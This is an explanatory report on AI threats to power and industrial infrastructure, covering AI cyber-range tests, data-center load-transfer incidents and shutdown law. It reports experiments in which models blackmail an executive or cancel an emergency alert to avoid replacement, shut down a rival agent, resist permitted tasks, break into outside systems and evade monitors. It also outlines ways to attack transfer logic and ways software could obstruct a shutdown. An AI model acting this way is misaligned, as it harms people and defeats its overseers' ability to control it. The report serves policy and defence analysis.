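In October 2026 the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's attack objectives, and that one run went from breaching the outer defenses to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when customers take this threat seriously.

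InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary and reports that a person had to approve each use of a security flaw and each action with a physical effect. The models were therefore not entirely on their own, but they also had no engineering documents, which an agent working at a plant would probably have.

Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often found another way. In one run, a local-control setting prevented them from starting a motor remotely, much as the key switch at the Saudi refinery was supposed to block reprogramming.

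The most useful finding for a plant's designer is that a single SCADA gateway, the computer that links the operators' screens to the machines, had open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them and falsify the operators' screens at the same time.

The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. They mainly saved time and reduced the need for specialists. In May, Dragos reported a similar conclusion from a real intrusion at several Mexican government organizations. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to survey the networks, and the AI identified a water-management system as a possible route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

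It is harder to test whether a model understands a particular plant well enough to break it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are entering their OT problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. The people behind Triton had access to a real refinery for months and still made a mistake that shut it down. Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory doesn't show that a model would avoid such mistakes, although even a clumsy attack can cause an outage.

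### A hardened office network

In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* concluded from its tests that AI systems were far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish, though that conclusion is already partly out of date. The systems' results varied from run to run, and they left warning signs when the network had defenses.

On December 1 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the designers deliberately left no route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost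 $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy had automatic security software on its computers but no security staff to respond. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended, though the models had no passwords. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that AISI hadn't seen from AI before.

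The range contains no industrial controls, so Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen test remain more direct evidence about plants. But Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary IT in April, and intruders reached the Saudi refinery's controls through its office network. The Zero Energy result therefore matters a great deal for any plant whose safety depends on a well-run office network between the internet and the turbines.

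Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He also expects models with similar skill and openly available weights to be released during 2027. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company can watch for misuse or cut off the user.

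### The server-room experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would turn against the company they worked for. In most of the simulations, described in *Agentic misalignment*, the model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email. Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace Alex that day with a system with the opposite goals. In one version, Alex could blackmail the executive over an affair.

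In the more extreme server-room version, the executive is trapped in a room where the temperature and oxygen level will kill him, and an automatic alert goes out to the emergency services. Alex can cancel alerts, a power meant for drills and false alarms. Its instructions say to cancel only when certain that the alarm is false, and warn that canceling could endanger people in the building.

Anthropic also ran a control version in which the model had no conflict with the executive. It excluded any model that canceled the alert in more than 1% of control runs, since such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. Anthropic then ran the full scenario 100 times with each of the ten remaining models. The table shows the results alongside the same models' blackmail rates under the same two pressures, a conflicting goal and the threat of replacement.

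| Model | Canceled the alert | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 95% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% | 65% |

Seven of the ten models canceled the alert in more than half of their runs, and their written reasoning often showed that they did so to prevent the replacement. But a model's behavior in one kind of emergency is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed the executive in most runs but almost never let him die, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.5 also canceled the alert far less often than they resorted to blackmail. DeepSeek-R1 canceled the alert more often than it resorted to blackmail.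 Given these differences, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was too sweeping in concluding that current models have almost no firm limits when their goals or survival are at stake.

Written rules only partly prevented harmful behavior. When Anthropic added direct instructions to Claude Opus 4's prompt, including one not to jeopardize human safety, the model's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking secret documents in a related scenario fell from 96% to 75%. An instruction not to touch a turbine's protective relay might work about as well, so a plant's owner would want a stronger safeguard.

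### A contrived scenario

One objection is that no company would build such a system and that the story steers the model toward harm. The software developer Simon Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived", and Anthropic agrees. Its researchers repeatedly adjusted their prompts to bring out harmful behavior in two Claude models, and they closed off the harmless alternatives. They also acknowledge that placing all the important facts close together may have nudged the models to use every one of them. When Anthropic removed both the conflicting goal and the threat, the blackmail stopped. As of 2025, the company knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like this.

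Anthropic replies that it wanted to find out whether there are acts a model won't commit under any pressure, and that an unlikely scenario can settle this. The company also checked whether the models were playing along with an obvious test. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, it told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real or an evaluation. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated.

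This is good evidence that models don't misbehave only because they recognize that a scenario is fictional, but it has limits. The model called the situation real in only about 107 runs, and those runs weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. What a model writes about its situation also may not match what drives its output. The check covered only blackmail by one model, not the server-room scenario.

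An owner can't use these percentages to estimate how often an agent would misbehave at a power plant, but can learn more from how the alarm was set up. Canceling false alarms is a reasonable job for software, but the same access let the model stop a genuine call for help. The company in the story could have avoided the problem by sending the alert straight to the emergency services, with no way for the AI to stop it. A plant can likewise make sure that an AI can't block its gas detectors or emergency stop buttons. Anthropic recommends that a person approve any irreversible action by a model.

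### Newer models

All ten models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tests. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it reported fewer overeager or mistaken actions than from any earlier model. But more capable models are given harder work and less supervision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic also said failures of alignment, meaning departures from what people intend, could be more dangerous in this model than in any before it.

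ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports on controlled experiments with Mythos 5, a later model. When several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. In other tests, it resisted or tried to renegotiate tasks that it had permission to do. At a power plant, the rival agent might be the one running the cooling pumps, and an agent that resisted or tried to renegotiate an operator's order could delay an emergency shutdown.

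Models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that an agent also acted on outside people and organizations without permission in tests that AISI disclosed in August 2026. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

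People disagree about what such incidents mean. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence in recent high-profile cases that AI agents act of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without volition. The four Claude incidents partly support this view, since the models had false information about where they were. But the models still intruded into the systems of outside organizations. Engineers who practice on a digital copy of a plant could make the same mistake as the testers. An agent told that it was experimenting on a simulation would then be changing the settings of a real turbine. To prevent this, the copy should have no connection to the plant.

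Good behavior in tests is also becoming weaker evidence of how models behave in actual use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If newer models behave better when they recognize a test, as Claude Opus 4 did, tests will overstate how well they behave.

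### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as low, up from very low in February. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

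They also thought that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had to judge Anthropic's models by the company's own account of them. This is a larger problem than Anthropic's power to veto publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and made only minor edits, and the review still contains criticism, so the veto probably did not soften it much.

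The Zero Energy results don't overturn METR's conclusion. They came from another company's models, and nobody was watching the simulated network, whereas much of Anthropic's argument depends on its models being unable to do serious harm unnoticed. But if a risk is low because models lack skill, it will rise as they become more skilled, unless safeguards or training improve enough to compensate.

"Catastrophic" is also a high threshold. A cracked turbine or a week without power would be a disaster for the owner of an on-site plant but would probably fall well below it. Anthropic and METR also assessed the models of mid-2026, and the plant controllers installed that year will probably remain in use through many later generations of AI.

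## The loss of 1,500 megawatts of data center load in Virginia

An intruder or AI agent inside a data center may be able to disturb the public grid without access to a turbine. Sites with backup power have equipment that can instantly disconnect their servers from the grid, and transfer logic is the set of rules for when it disconnects and reconnects them. On July 10, 2024, with no attack involved, transfer logic at data centers in Virginia removed about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid during 82 seconds of trouble on one power line.

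### Six dips in 82 seconds

NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, which failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line at about 7:00 p.m. and left a permanent short circuit. Relays opened the line's breakers almost at once, as they should. Many faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves, so the breakers then closed automatically to check whether this one had cleared. Each end of the line tried three times, and every attempt brought the short circuit back. The two ends made their first attempt together, so the surrounding area had six voltage dips, including the one from the original fault.

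| Dip | Time (p.m.) | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:00:23 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 7:00:24 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 7:00:39 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 7:00:45 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 7:01:40 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 7:01:45 | 81.7 | 59 |

The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the six dips, which together lasted about a third of a second. At the third dip, roughly 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid without being disconnected by the utility's equipment, and it did not come back for hours.

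The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small, as the frequency formula would predict for a grid with so much spinning machinery. The voltage reached 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. Still, NERC compared the loss to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning, the American Public Power Association reports.

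### Why the data centers left together

NERC asked the owners what happened and found three kinds of behavior. An ordinary UPS switches the servers from its batteries back to the grid when the voltage recovers, usually within moments. It may be a single unit of 2 to 5 megawatts or thousands of small ones in the racks. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

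The third kind caused most of the loss. Some data centers count voltage dips and switch to backup power after too many in a short time, typically three in one minute. They stay on backup power until someone reconnects them manually. NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy.

The rule is sensible for a single site, since a grid that has dipped three times may well dip again. But many sites had much the same rule. The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, so every counter with the typical setting reached its limit at the same moment. Neither the line's breakers nor the counters had malfunctioned. If the counters had required three dips within 10 seconds, none of them would have acted, and hundreds of megawatts would have stayed on the grid.

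### A larger loss in 2026

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025. A much bigger one began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The grid's voltage then jumped, causing a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid as well. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the power its grid was supplying. The two groups add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because some of the first had already returned. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced.

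PJM's operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes; NERC's rules allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the relays had cleared the fault normally and the data centers should have stayed connected. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, the data centers' owners were slow to take an interest because their servers had kept running, so their own logs showed no problem.

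The second wave is important for security because someone who controlled only the first group of data centers could have triggered it without any access to the second group. About 37 megawatts followed in the second wave for every 100 megawatts in the first.

### What a deliberate transfer could do

Whoever controls the transfer logic of many sites could disconnect a large block of load without waiting for a line to fail, and could include sites that no single fault would affect. An attacker could also bring the load back suddenly, which did not happen in 2024. NERC's review found no significant problems with reconnection that day but warns that an uncontrolled return could cause them.

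The evidence for severe damage is limited. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) warns that attackers might start simultaneous disconnections that destabilize the grid, but it doesn't simulate such an attack. NERC's voluntary guideline on large loads provides stronger evidence. In one simulation, a data center drops off the grid and quickly returns, and several generators fall out of step with the rest of the system. The simulation doesn't involve an attacker, and one example can't show how common the danger is.

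The guideline links this danger to data centers built beside power plants where the transmission lines are weak. If the servers suddenly stop drawing power, the plant is still producing it, and the lines may be unable to carry it all away. A grid-connected site with a large on-site plant at the end of a long line would face this danger.

The real events are a better guide to the effects of a single, one-way transfer. A sudden loss of 3,800 megawatts on a summer morning did not seriously endanger the grid, so an attacker who transferred the same sites at the same hour would probably have caused the same nine minutes of imbalance. Worse effects would require more load, a weaker part of the grid or repeated switching. None of the studies cited here estimates how much load would be enough.

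Getting control of many sites would also be hard because data centers use equipment from different vendors and their owners choose different settings. NERC's review notes that each site's response depends on both. This variety would be much less of an obstacle if one supplier could update the UPS units at dozens of sites remotely, or if one company managed all its data centers from a single console.

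Islanded data centers can't disturb the public grid like this, but their own turbines would take the full effect of a sudden transfer to backup power. AI training centers without a UPS for their servers have less transfer logic to corrupt. However, their servers might shut down in a deep voltage dip, which would affect a generator in much the same way.

### NERC's alert

NERC first surveyed the companies that run the grid about what they knew of these customers, through an alert in September 2025. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, grid models could not predict how 25,504 of 33,282 megawatts of operating data center load, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. Many of the companies also had no process for setting protection requirements for large loads (NERC, 2026).

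On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a level 3 alert, its highest level. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" and required grid planners and operators to report on them by August 3. They face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. NERC did not send the alert to data centers.

Several of the actions concern transfer logic. Planners should collect each site's UPS settings, the conditions that make it switch to backup power, the voltage at which it reconnects, and how long it waits to do so. Utilities should test new sites with the servers running, if possible at voltages 10% above and 10% below normal. They should also work with owners to help sites stay connected through short disturbances, an ability engineers call ride-through. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied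 that NERC should respect the technical limits of the equipment and not single out one industry.

None of the seven actions is about cybersecurity, although two could help somewhat against a compromise. One is to install fault recorders, which measure what a site actually does. If someone had secretly changed the transfer logic, a recorder could reveal it after the next disturbance, whatever the site's own software reported. The other is to review the grid's protection again when a data center changes its electrical settings, but that only works for changes the utility knows about. Because of the alert, grid companies will also hold detailed files on what makes each data center disconnect from the grid, and those files will need protection.

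### Ride-through rules and the missing security rule

On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file the first binding standards for data centers by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) said that voluntary timelines were no longer enough. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the drafts passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

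These first standards won't set a minimum for ride-through, which is what failed in Virginia. PJM (2026) explains that a continent-wide minimum needs more technical work, and NERC expects to address it in 2027. Texas has already adopted its own ride-through rule, which a draft NERC paper recommends as a baseline for the rest of the continent, Texas RE reports. PJM filed ride-through requirements on November 16, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as saying it wants to prevent a repeat of July 22. In a September draft, PJM (2026) gave sites already under development until November 2027 to comply, or a year after they start operating if that is later.

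The cybersecurity of transfer logic is still mostly up to the owners. FERC didn't ask for anything on it in its order. NERC (2026) lists five draft standards whose titles cover interconnection, studies, operating data, communications and protection settings. None of the titles mentions security, though the standards themselves may cover it. According to NERC's gaps paper, before these drafts no reliability standard required large customers to keep intruders or malicious insiders out of the systems that control their load. NERC's cybersecurity standards, which include background checks for staff with access to critical systems, bind only companies on its register, and most data centers aren't on it.

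The new rules would put the larger data centers on that register, so NERC could apply a security standard to them. Until then, owners can follow the voluntary guideline. Besides separate networks and controlled remote access, it recommends that they check their suppliers' security, test their own systems for weaknesses, and agree with the utility on a joint plan for cyber incidents.

Ride-through rules are only a partial substitute, because an intruder could change a UPS's settings a year after it passed its opening-day tests. But the rules would keep the sites the intruder hadn't reached on the grid, which might prevent a second wave of disconnections. Limiting how fast load returns would also help. NERC's review recommends that utilities and large customers agree on a rate, and a device on site could enforce it even if the UPS were compromised, provided nobody can change the limit over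 the network.

### When leaving the grid helps

The ability to leave the grid can also prevent a blackout. On July 2, 2026, a heat wave pushed demand on PJM's grid to a record 168,158 megawatts. PJM estimated that it could meet that peak because customers cut their demand by 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts, according to Advanced Energy United, an industry group. This reduction was larger than the accidental loss on July 22, but it helped because the grid was short of power and PJM was expecting the cut. The figure covers all kinds of customers, so it doesn't show how much data centers contributed.

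In May 2026 the US Department of Energy issued an emergency order that let PJM call on large customers with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that data centers reduced their demand under the order, but not by how much. PJM (2026) logged two warnings in July that it might need backup generators in an emergency. A similar federal order followed in October, when the government estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

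PJM wanted to make such reductions routine by cutting off new data centers without their own power supply before turning to other customers. FERC rejected that plan in October, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. PJM can't switch off individual sites itself and relies on utilities and states to do so. Flexible demand is still under consideration, though. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists flexible service, for customers who can reduce their use on request, among the five issues that FERC told six grid operators to address.

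This is another case of dual-use access, since the equipment that relieves the grid in a heat wave also disturbed it on July 22. The risk of misuse depends on how the request reaches the sites. An intruder would have to deceive many people if a grid operator phones each site, but could control every site by sending a single signal if they all respond to it automatically. NERC's alert allows instructions by voice, SCADA or other means, so both arrangements are possible.

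A data center could reduce the risk by slowly carrying out every outside request to cut its power use, whoever sends it. If its own controls spread a 300-megawatt reduction over ten minutes, generators elsewhere would have time to reduce their output. That is fast enough for a forecast heat wave, and it would prevent an intruder from using a request to cause a sudden drop. The site would still need to switch to backup power instantly when the grid really failed, so the equipment that detects a real failure would need its own protection.

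## Shutdown laws and proposals: who can cut the power

Cutting the electricity is the simplest way to stop an AI system, because it works on any model and doesn't require anyone to understand what the model is doing. But the data centers that left the grid in Virginia kept running on batteries and diesel generators, and a site with its own gas plant can keep running as long as it has gas.

A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off certain large customers in an emergency, and a bill in the US Congress would let the federal government order an AI company to shut down a model. Neither mentions stopping a data center's own power plant.

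### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies to customers of ERCOT, the main Texas grid. It took effect on June 20, 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). The law's most forceful provision doesn't use the 75-megawatt threshold that summaries usually give.

| Provision | Sites it covers | Who gives the order | What the site must do |
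|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Sites on transmission-voltage lines that connect after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas facilities | ERCOT, with the local utility carrying it out | Give up grid power |
| Backup generation | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with enough backup for at least half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility | Run the backup generators or cut demand |
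| Paid reductions | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT, with at least 24 hours' notice | Cut demand until the emergency ends |

Firm load shed is the deliberate disconnection of customers when a grid can't supply everyone. Each utility must have a protocol for it and install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can order the use of backup generation only after it has used nearly all the reserves it buys on the market. Texas's utility commission may lower the 75-megawatt threshold for new connections.

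The choice between running the generators and cutting demand makes sense for a grid operator, since either one frees the same amount of power for other customers. But only cutting demand helps someone trying to stop the computers, because a data center that switches to its own generators complies fully with the order and keeps running every job.

The law also counts equipment as backup generation only if it cannot export power to the grid and can carry at least 50% of the site's demand. The gas plant at Abilene can carry at most 44% of the present server load, so it would not qualify unless the site has other generators. Crusoe's planned expansion could change this. The load-shed rule probably doesn't apply to the first Abilene halls either, because they started up in September 2025.

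An islanded data center has no grid connection for ERCOT to cut. Another section of the law covers new data centers that want to share an existing power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study such a deal, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. The commission can require the data center to reduce its load, or the power station to supply the grid, during certain events. Texas wrote the law to prevent blackouts, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it isn't a mechanism for shutting down AI.

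### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Semafor reports that the agents were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. A day after the disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to deal with such cases, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

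The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year. Google's cooling software almost certainly cost far too little to qualify, but a general model working as an agent at a power plant might qualify.

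Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The bill counts the following as incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
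- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Loss of control is the broadest trigger. It includes disobeying the operator in cases involving critical infrastructure, so an agent that ignored an order at a power plant could meet the definition even if it caused no damage.

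A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about half of what Anthropic pays SpaceX each day for computing at Memphis, so the fine alone might not be enough to make a company comply. The attorney general could also sue.

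The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, happened during a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered it. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their environment. The bill's description of red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment supports that argument, but the bill doesn't define other structured testing.

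A bigger gap for sites with their own plants is that the order goes to the AI company. At Abilene, that company would be OpenAI, but other organizations run the cloud service and hold the power plant's permit. If OpenAI's shutdown command failed, it would have to ask one of them to switch off the data halls, and the bill doesn't clearly require them to do so. The bill doesn't mention electricity, and a company could apparently comply with software alone. CISA could close much of this gap by requiring, in its detailed rules, at least one shutdown method that doesn't pass through the servers.

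H.R. 9917 was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. In a statement published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, one supporter of the bill points out that no law now guarantees that the largest AI developers can shut their systems down. DW notes that even with the bill, the government would depend on the companies' cooperation. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

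### Shutting down a site with its own plant

Suppose officials want to stop a data center with a grid connection, a gas plant, batteries and diesel generators, and the ordinary shutdown commands have failed. If they start at the grid and work inward, several organizations have to act.

| Step | Who has to act | What still powers the servers | How software could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the grid breaker | The utility | The gas plant | By closing the breaker again, if it can reach the utility's controls |
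| Close the fuel valve | The gas supplier or plant staff | Batteries, and turbines with another fuel | By blocking or reversing a remote command to the valve |
| Disconnect the batteries, or wait for them to run down | Site electricians | Backup generators | By overriding the battery controls |
| Block the backup generators | Site staff or a contractor | Nothing | By starting them before anyone reaches them |

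Opening the grid breaker leaves the data center running on its own power plant. If the plant is too small for the whole load, the site has to cut power to some data halls, and whoever controls the job scheduler may be able to choose which jobs keep running.

Closing the fuel valve stops the turbines once they have burned the gas left in the pipe. A hand-operated valve is safer than a remote one because software can't reopen it. Plant staff may be able to stop the turbines faster with the emergency stop on each one. Closing the valve won't be enough if the turbines can also burn diesel, as the Abilene association has asked to do.

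The UPS batteries run down within minutes, though a large battery installation like the one at Memphis might last much longer. The diesel generators then start automatically and can run for a day or more.

This sequence is almost the worst possible, because each cut triggers the next power source to start and gives any hostile software more warning. It would be better to block the generators and disconnect the large batteries first, while the site is running normally, and then stop the plant and open the grid breaker at nearly the same time.

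Opening the breakers that feed the server halls is a more direct way to cut the power. They are downstream of the grid, the plant and the diesel generators, so opening a hall's breakers cuts it off from all three at once. Only the batteries inside the hall would be left, and those run down quickly. Staff would still have to disconnect the halls one at a time to protect the turbines. The cooling should stay on until the last servers have stopped.

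Software could also obstruct staff by locking doors, showing a breaker as open when it is closed, or changing the controllers' passwords, as the intruders did at the smaller Polish heat plant. Staff need a way into the switch rooms that works without the door computers, and a gauge or visible switch position that confirms the power is off. They should then padlock the breakers open, since a remote command can otherwise close a motorized breaker again.

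This is routine work for electricians, who lock out equipment before they repair it. The hard part is probably knowing in advance who has the authority and the keys. With four organizations involved at a site, a shutdown that looks easy on a wiring diagram could take hours of phone calls.

### The case for a physical off switch

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued at a conference in September 2025 that safety has to be built into the hardware (The Next Platform, *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*). He said that most safety work is in software and assumes that someone can pull the plug. He didn't deny that this was possible, but he called the models "really devious" and wanted to make sure it was.

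Ho proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric, the layer that coordinates the machines in an AI cluster. Such a switch would have a large advantage at a site with its own power plant, because it stops the computing regardless of where the electricity comes from. But it would be close to the job scheduler, so an intruder or AI agent that controlled the cluster might be able to disable it, unless the switch had separate circuits and nobody could change its settings from the servers. Ho also wanted sensors in the chips to detect unusual patterns of computing, which could help decide when to use the switch.

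Some people who work on AI safety would rather start with the energy sector, because breakers and valves can still work when the safeguards inside the computers have failed. They also argue that software is easy to copy and move, whereas a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cables and permits, and is hard to hide. A government could make a grid connection conditional on a tested shutdown procedure. They would leave it to a security or AI agency, rather than utilities, to judge whether a model is dangerous.

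Supporters of this plan acknowledge that on-site plants are its obvious weakness. A strict rule for grid customers might encourage developers to build off-grid, which would leave the government with less control than before. To avoid this, a shutdown requirement would have to apply to the data center itself, wherever it gets its power. Off-grid gas plants still need air permits, so regulators have some contact with these sites. But air permits aren't designed for shutting down data centers, and using them that way would probably require new legislation.

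*Can't we just unplug it?* calls the difficulty of switching off an AI system *un-unpluggability*. The essay grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked the question in its title. It lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: it gains power too quickly for people to react, it gains power without people noticing the danger, it has no single point of failure, people depend on it, it can defend itself, and it can spread or copy itself.

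An on-site plant mainly adds to the third property, because anyone trying to stop the system has to find and disable more sources of power. The essay identifies no clear remedy for such redundancy in general. The problem is more manageable in a data center, where the sources are large machines shown in engineering drawings.

Dependence may be harder to deal with. According to the essay, it will create the first serious resistance to unplugging AI, and the dispute over Southaven already looks a little like this. A complaint about air pollution was enough to bring the federal government in on xAI's side. Nobody in that case claimed that the AI was out of control, but the dispute suggests how much opposition an official might meet after ordering a shutdown on uncertain evidence.

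### What officials wanted in RAND's exercises

RAND, an American research organization, has studied what a government would do in such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

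Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Some thought off switches should be physically built into machines, in case the software was compromised. Others worried about the switches' security and about civil rights. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too. An order to close a gas valve might never arrive, or the person at the valve might be unable to tell whether it was real.

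The exercises are better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of what would work. About two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the rest were current or former government officials. They mostly discussed robots, vehicles and infrastructure rather than the data centers that run AI. But they considered isolating suspect data centers one of the few steps worth taking no matter who was behind the attack.

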